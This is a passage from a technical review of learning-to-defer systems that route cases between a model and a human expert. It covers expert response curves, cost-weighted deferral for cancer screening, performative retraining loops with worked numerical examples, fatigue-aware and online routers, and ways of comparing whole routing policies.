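The estimate also holds only if the old response curve still applies. GPT-4o had no internet access, while the participants could search the web and find evidence that it lacked. GPT-5.6 Sol can search too, so its evidence probably overlaps more with people's. The statements on which its confidence stays low after a search may be ones that people can't settle by searching either.

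### Expert readers

An earlier experiment suggests that a curve measured on the public may not describe specialists. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with and without an AI's probabilities. The correct answer was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet seeing its probabilities didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing them improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

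Radiologists and fact-checkers also made different mistakes when they combined the AI's evidence with their own. In a simple model of how people update their beliefs, someone who correctly combines two independent pieces of evidence gives each a weight of 1. The fact-checkers mainly trusted themselves too much, giving their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. The radiologists mainly trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88.

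The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This overlap makes it less likely that the disclosed probability alone determines a radiologist's accuracy. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested training AI tools to focus on information that people don't already use. This would reduce the overlap and make the response curve more reliable.

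Showing fact-checkers the AI's probability on deferred statements made almost no difference. Showing it to radiologists could do harm, because a router tends to defer the cases on which the AI is uncertain. The radiology researchers calculated the best way to divide X-rays between the AI, radiologists alone and radiologists with AI help. For one common finding, when missed cases were weighted heavily enough, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without AI help.

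That calculation used accuracy from readings in which no router had selected the patients, so it assumes that radiologists would be just as accurate on routed cases. According to the study, delegation could change how hard radiologists expect their cases to be. Measuring a response curve for radiologists would help test the assumption, but neither experiment included that measurement for a routed list.

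### Base rates that people don't know

The fact-checkers always knew the base rate or the AI's probability, and they got feedback after every statement. The participants in the galaxy study by Pesenti and colleagues had neither this information nor feedback, and they were less accurate on a set with 90% smooth galaxies than on a balanced one. A response curve like the fact-checkers', which is lowest near 0.5, would predict the opposite.

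A hospital that doesn't tell its radiologists the base rate on their new list can't rely on a curve measured when the probabilities were disclosed. It could disclose the rate or measure accuracy on lists with different undisclosed rates. The second option gives up the method's main advantage, because the hospital would need a new measurement for each kind of list.

### When some errors cost more

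V(x) counts every error equally, which is reasonable for neutral statements from Wikipedia but not for cancer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky point out that the curve can represent any outcome the designer can observe, as long as the outcome depends only on the disclosed probability. If a miss is C times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital can replace accuracy with the expected cost of a reading:

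$$L(x)=C\,x\,\big(1-\text{sensitivity}(x)\big)+(1-x)\big(1-\text{specificity}(x)\big)$$

The expected loss is Cx if the system closes a case as negative and 1 − x if it calls the case positive. The router should defer the case when L(x) is lower than both.

Suppose the software puts the chance of cancer at 2% on each of 1,000 screens. If it closes them all, it misses 20 cancers and makes no other errors. A radiologist with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity would miss 3 cancers and raise 98 false alarms, for a total of 101 errors. By accuracy alone, the software should close the screens. But if a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the software's errors are as bad as 400 false alarms and the radiologist's are as bad as 158, so the screens should go to the radiologist.

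To use this rule, the hospital needs separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity at the low probabilities typical of screening. Estimating a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 points takes about 200 cancers. If 2% of screens show cancer, that means about 10,000 readings for one point on the curve.

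## Training a router whose choices change the expert

The response curve lets a designer choose a router from one set of measurements. A hospital could instead skip the separate experiment and keep retraining its router on the radiologist's latest answers. But if each new router changes how she reads, those answers reflect how she read under the previous router, and retraining may not lead to the best router.

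To drop the fixed-expert assumption, let a(x; r) be the expert's accuracy on case x under router r. The joint loss becomes

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}+r(x)\,(1-a(x;r))\big]$$

The router now affects the loss in two ways, because it decides who handles each case and also changes how well the expert does on hers. Suppose r′ is the same router as r except that it also defers case x₀. The expected number of correct answers changes by

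$$\underbrace{a(x_0;r')-\max_y P(y\mid x_0)}_{\text{gain on the added case}}+\underbrace{\sum_{x\ \text{deferred by}\ r}\big[a(x;r')-a(x;r)\big]}_{\text{change on her other cases}}$$

The ideal deferral rule considers only the gain on the added case. So does Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss.

### Stable and best policies

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of models that change the data they are judged on. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the customer more interest because of it, and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those data:

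$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

In deferral, Z consists of a case, its true class and the expert's answer. The router affects the expert's answers but not the patients or their diseases.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces, so retraining it on those data leaves it unchanged. A stable model can still have a higher performative risk than another model, because the other model would produce different data. As *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes, an optimal model's risk is never higher than a stable model's.

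Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the prediction. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a quarter of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 76.7% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 76.7% of the time. But a prediction of 90% has a lower average squared error (0.170 compared with 0.179). It raises the chance of heads to 80%, which makes the coin easier to predict, and this lowers the error by more than overstating the chance raises it.

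They also proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. A strongly convex loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. Deferral doesn't satisfy these conditions if the loss is a count of errors, because a count changes in jumps.

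### When retraining lowers accuracy

Suppose a model's confidence is calibrated and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The router defers the fraction q of cases with the lowest confidence, so the cut-off is 0.5 + 0.5q. The expert's accuracy is 0.65 + 0.25q on every deferred case, perhaps because seeing a fuller range of cases keeps her alert. All cases are equally hard for her, so there is no composition effect.

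The hospital first defers every case to the expert and finds that she is right 90% of the time. It then retrains the router as if that figure were fixed, so the new router defers only the 80% of cases on which the model's confidence is below 90%. Her accuracy on these cases is 85%, so the next router defers only those on which the model's confidence is below 85%. In general, if one router defers a share q of all cases, the next defers 0.3 + 0.5q.

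| Share deferred | Accuracy the hospital expected | Expert's accuracy | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 91% | 85% | 87% |
| 70% | 87.3% | 82.5% | 85.5% |
| 65% | 85.6% | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| 60% (settled) | 84% | 80% | 84% |

Each time, the hospital expects a small improvement but gets a decline. The process settles when the router defers 60% of cases. The model's confidence at the cut-off is then 80%, the same as the expert's accuracy, so moving any single case across the cut-off would seem to bring no benefit.

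Yet deferring every case would be six points better. The whole system's accuracy is 0.75 + 0.15q, so each additional deferred case adds 0.15 correct answers on average. When q is 0.6, all of this gain comes from the expert becoming slightly more accurate on her other cases.

Counting her time can change the answer. Suppose the hospital would accept one extra error to save 20 readings, so that each reading counts as 0.05 of an error. Deferring all 100 cases is then worth 90 − 5 = 85 correct answers. Retraining with the same penalty settles at 40% deferred, which is worth only 81 − 2 = 79. But if a reading counts as more than 0.15 of an error, the best policy is to defer nothing, and retraining ends up there too.

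The expert might instead become less accurate as her list grows. If her accuracy is 0.95 − 0.25q, retraining from q = 1 gives q values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.55, and again settles at 0.6. She is again right 80% of the time and the system 84%. This time the best policy defers less, at 45%, and reaches 85.1%. At that policy's cut-off, the expert would be right 84% of the time and the model only 72.5%, but sending her more of these cases would lose as many correct answers on the rest of her list as it gained.

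A hospital that looked only at data from the settled router would see the same figures in both versions, so it couldn't tell whether to defer more cases or fewer.

Retraining settles in these examples because the expert's accuracy changes by only a quarter of a point for each point of q. If it changed by more than half a point, retraining would move away from the stable point. The router would then end up deferring everything or nothing if the expert did better on longer lists, and would swing between deferring too many cases and too few if the expert did worse on them.

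### Evidence on repeated retraining

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) studies a similar loop with real people. A company trains a model on people's decisions, shows them its suggestions, and then trains the next model on the decisions they make with its help. In the experiment, 1,408 people each solved ten knapsack problems, choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The suggestions came from models of varying quality.

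People improved on the suggestions at many levels of model quality, but they sometimes submitted a worse solution than the one they had been shown. Paying them for better solutions had no detectable effect. From these responses, Sühr and colleagues estimated that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the highest possible value, but they didn't retrain a model on the participants' answers. The model gave advice on every problem, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a router chooses which cases people get.

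They also warn that a company which treats human decisions as the truth can't tell whether retraining helps or hurts. This problem is extreme in deferral. If a hospital treated the radiologist's own diagnosis as correct, she would seem to be right on every deferred X-ray, and the retrained router would send her nearly everything.

A simulation by Greenwood and colleagues is more encouraging. In their setting, people choose when to hand a decision to a machine, and a designer keeps improving the machine for the situations in which people use it. This process always settles on a final machine, though in one example that machine did nearly the opposite of the best one. In simulations with simple linear tasks, the final machine performed almost as well as the best one when people and machines could observe many features. But people's skill at a given decision never changed in these simulations,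 so the result gives little reason for optimism about experts whose skill depends on the router.

### Routers that track an expert's accuracy

The router by Mou and colleagues uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, to track changes in the expert's accuracy. The network decides whether to defer each image based on the image's features and whether the expert's most recently checked answer was right.

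The researchers tested the router on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. It was between 0.9 and 3.3 percentage points more accurate than ordinary deferral. When they replayed the annotators' real answers in their original order, the gains were between 0.8 and 3.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points in the simulations, so most of the benefit came from learning when in a session the annotator tended to do badly.

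The annotators had labelled these images without a router, so a router couldn't have affected their accuracy. In a real hospital, if the router made the radiologist less accurate, the feedback would eventually show this and the router would send her fewer cases. That is the right response if she is overloaded. But if she does better with a fuller list, as in the first version of the example, having fewer cases makes her even less accurate, and the router would probably drift towards the stable point of 60%.

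Mou and colleagues point out that a router that rarely defers gets little feedback, so it may not detect when the expert has recovered. They suggest occasionally deferring a case just to check.

Online methods learn while the system is running instead of from a fixed set of examples. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows experts to join or leave and their accuracy to drift. After each case, the router learns only whether the chosen model or expert was right. It sometimes picks at random to keep learning about options it would otherwise ignore.

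The main result is a limit on regret, the difference between the router's total loss and that of the best single rule in hindsight. Under the paper's assumptions, regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3). The limit on average regret per case therefore falls to a tenth of its size when the number of cases grows 1,000-fold.

But low regret doesn't guarantee a good router if the router's choices change the expert's accuracy. Dang and colleagues assume that the whole sequence of cases, available experts and costs is fixed before the router makes its random choices. They therefore judge the best rule in hindsight by the expert accuracy recorded under the router. In the invented example, a router that settled at 60% would have no regret by this measure. At the expert's recorded accuracy of 80%, deferring every case would seem to lower the system's accuracy from 84% to 80%, when it would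 actually raise it to 90%.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption explicit in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*. They call it "non-intervention", meaning that buying an expert's answer doesn't change what the answer or the outcome is likely to be. Their router buys numerical predictions from experts and learns to correct predictable errors, such as a weather model's consistently high forecasts. On four test streams, it had lower costs than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. The assumption is reasonable for a weather model, but a radiologist whose decision threshold changes with the cases on her list would violate it, and a correction learned on one list could be wrong on the next.

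### Routers that plan for workload

A router that predicts how its decisions will affect the expert can do better than one that only reacts. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of the first 50 X-rays she reads in a day and 70% of any after that. The model is right on 85% of the morning's 50 X-rays and 60% of the afternoon's 50. A router that considers each X-ray separately sends her all 100, which adds 2.5 correct answers in the morning and 5 in the afternoon. A router that plans for the whole day leaves the morning's X-rays to the model and sends her only the afternoon's. She is then right on 90% of them, which adds 15 correct answers.

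Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a router to plan in this way. Its choice for each image depends on the image and on how many cases it has already deferred that session. As that number grows, the simulated expert's accuracy first rises as she warms up and then falls as she tires. The router learns by trial and error to maximise accuracy over the whole session while keeping the share of deferred cases within set limits.

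On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the method averaged 74.0% accuracy across all levels of coverage, compared with 71.0% for the best of four other methods. In separate tests with known patterns of fatigue, the advantage was 5 points when the simulated expert tired quickly and less than 1 point when her accuracy stayed high.

No real person worked with this router. One test used a decline measured in real mammogram readers, from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but applied it to a simulated expert classifying images of colon tissue. The router also uses a simple model of fatigue, in which every case is equally tiring and equally hard for the expert, and she recovers only between sessions. Zhang and colleagues plan to let fatigue depend on the case.

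The referral rule by Kaza and colleagues, tested on a radar task, also accounts for an effect of the router on the operator, whose accuracy can change with the number of objects referred to her. But the rule assumes that she judges each object only from her own evidence and ignores the fact that the system referred it. In this model, a change in the mix of hostile and harmless objects therefore can't affect her sensitivity or specificity.

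### Controlling the mix of deferred cases

If the trouble comes from an unusual mix of classes, a hospital could limit how far the mix may change. Suppose it wants at most a share b of the deferred X-rays to be positive. If the expert's accuracy on each X-ray, a(x), is otherwise fixed, the best rule is to defer when

$$a(x)-\max_y P(y\mid x)\;\geq\;\lambda\,\big(P(y=1\mid x)-b\big)$$

λ sets how heavily the rule penalizes upsetting the mix, and the hospital raises it from zero until the rule meets the limit. With b = 10% and λ = 0.2, an X-ray with a 60% chance of being positive goes to the radiologist only if she is at least 10 percentage points more accurate on it than the model. An X-ray with a 5% chance goes to her even if the model is up to one percentage point more accurate. The rule may have to choose at random among borderline cases to meet the limit exactly.

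*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) handles similar constraints, including limits on how much the expert is used and on differences in error rates between demographic groups. It proves that finding the best rule that makes no random choices is computationally hard in general, even if the only limit is on use of the expert. For rare classes, it aims to balance the classifier's errors on the cases the classifier keeps, rather than control the mix of cases the expert receives. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) deals with imbalance between experts, not between classes.

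A strict limit on the mix of deferred cases can keep uncertain cases from reaching the expert. In the chest X-ray tests by Pesenti and colleagues, the base rate of collapsed lung rose from 3.2% to an estimated 12% to 16% in the deferred set. Among 1,000 deferred X-rays, that is about 120 to 155 collapsed lungs. To bring the share back to 3.2% without deferring more X-rays, the router could pass on only 32 of these. The model would have to decide the other 90 to 120, although these are among the cases where its predictions are least certain.

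The hospital could instead lower the share of positives by deferring more normal X-rays, but this would take about 2,800 to 3,800 extra readings. The true classes aren't known when the X-rays are routed, so the router would also have to rely on predicted probabilities, which may be inaccurate for a class that was rare in training.

The original mix also isn't necessarily the best one for the expert. In the galaxy study, people with a balanced set were more accurate than those whose set was 90% one class. If the expert's behaviour doesn't depend on the mix, a limit can't raise accuracy and may lower it. A limit is therefore most useful as a precaution when the hospital doesn't know how its radiologists will respond.

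A related option is to mix in easy cases. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example, whose router defers 200 X-rays, also sends the radiologist 100 easy ones, on which she is right 98% of the time and the model 99%. The ideal deferral rule would never send her these. The hospital would get one fewer of them right, but if we ignore her time, sending them is worthwhile if it makes her more than half a percentage point more accurate on the other 200. The hospital could avoid this loss by using the model's answers for the easy X-rays.

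It isn't clear that easy cases would help this much. The earlier experiments with inserted images mostly added positive cases, and they didn't use a router.

### What each method assumes about the expert

The table compares the methods that model changes in the expert's accuracy, including the response curve by Agarwal and colleagues.

| Method | What can change accuracy on a given case | Does the router cause the change? | Evidence |
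|---|---|---|---|
| Expert history (Mou and colleagues) | Time in the session | No | Simulations and replayed human answers |
| Online deferral (Dang and colleagues) | Any drift fixed in advance | No | Synthetic and existing datasets |
| Planning for fatigue (Zhang and colleagues) | Number of cases deferred so far | Yes | Simulations |
| Referral by task load (Kaza and colleagues) | Number of cases in the batch | Yes | 14 people in the router test |
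| Response curve (Agarwal and colleagues) | Disclosed share of positives or probability | Yes | 2,000 people in the policy test |

Only the last two studies include both a change caused by the router and tests on real people. The task-load rule covers how many cases people receive, and the response curve covers what they are told about the chance that a case is positive. Neither covers a radiologist who gradually responds to a mix of cases that nobody has described to her. Neither study repeatedly retrained a router on the answers of the people using it.

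### Comparing whole policies

To get from a stable policy to the best one, a hospital has to find out what would happen under policies it isn't using. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists three types of method researchers have used to look for performatively optimal models: derivative-free, bandit and plug-in.

A derivative-free method changes the policy a little and measures the result. In the original example, raising the deferred share from 60% to 70% would raise the whole system's accuracy from 84% to 85.5%. The hospital would miss this gain if it looked only at the added cases, where the expert and the model are each right 82.5% of the time. It has to compare the whole system's accuracy under the two policies, ideally by randomly assigning whole work sessions to one or the other. Reliably detecting a gain of 1.5 points would take about 9,000 cases under each policy, and more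 if results within a session are similar.

Bandit methods try several policies and gradually use the better ones more often, which reduces the number of patients exposed to a poor policy. They work less well if the expert takes weeks to adjust, because results from the first few days under a new policy may still reflect the old one.

A plug-in method estimates how the expert responds to the router, then calculates the best policy from that estimate. If the hospital measured her accuracy as 80% when 60% of cases were deferred and 85% when 80% were deferred, a straight line would correctly predict 90% when all were deferred. This method takes far fewer trials, but the prediction holds only if the line continues. If her accuracy instead levelled off at 85%, deferring every case would give an overall accuracy of 85%, while deferring 80% of cases would give 87%. The hospital should therefore test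 the calculated policy on a few sessions before adopting it.
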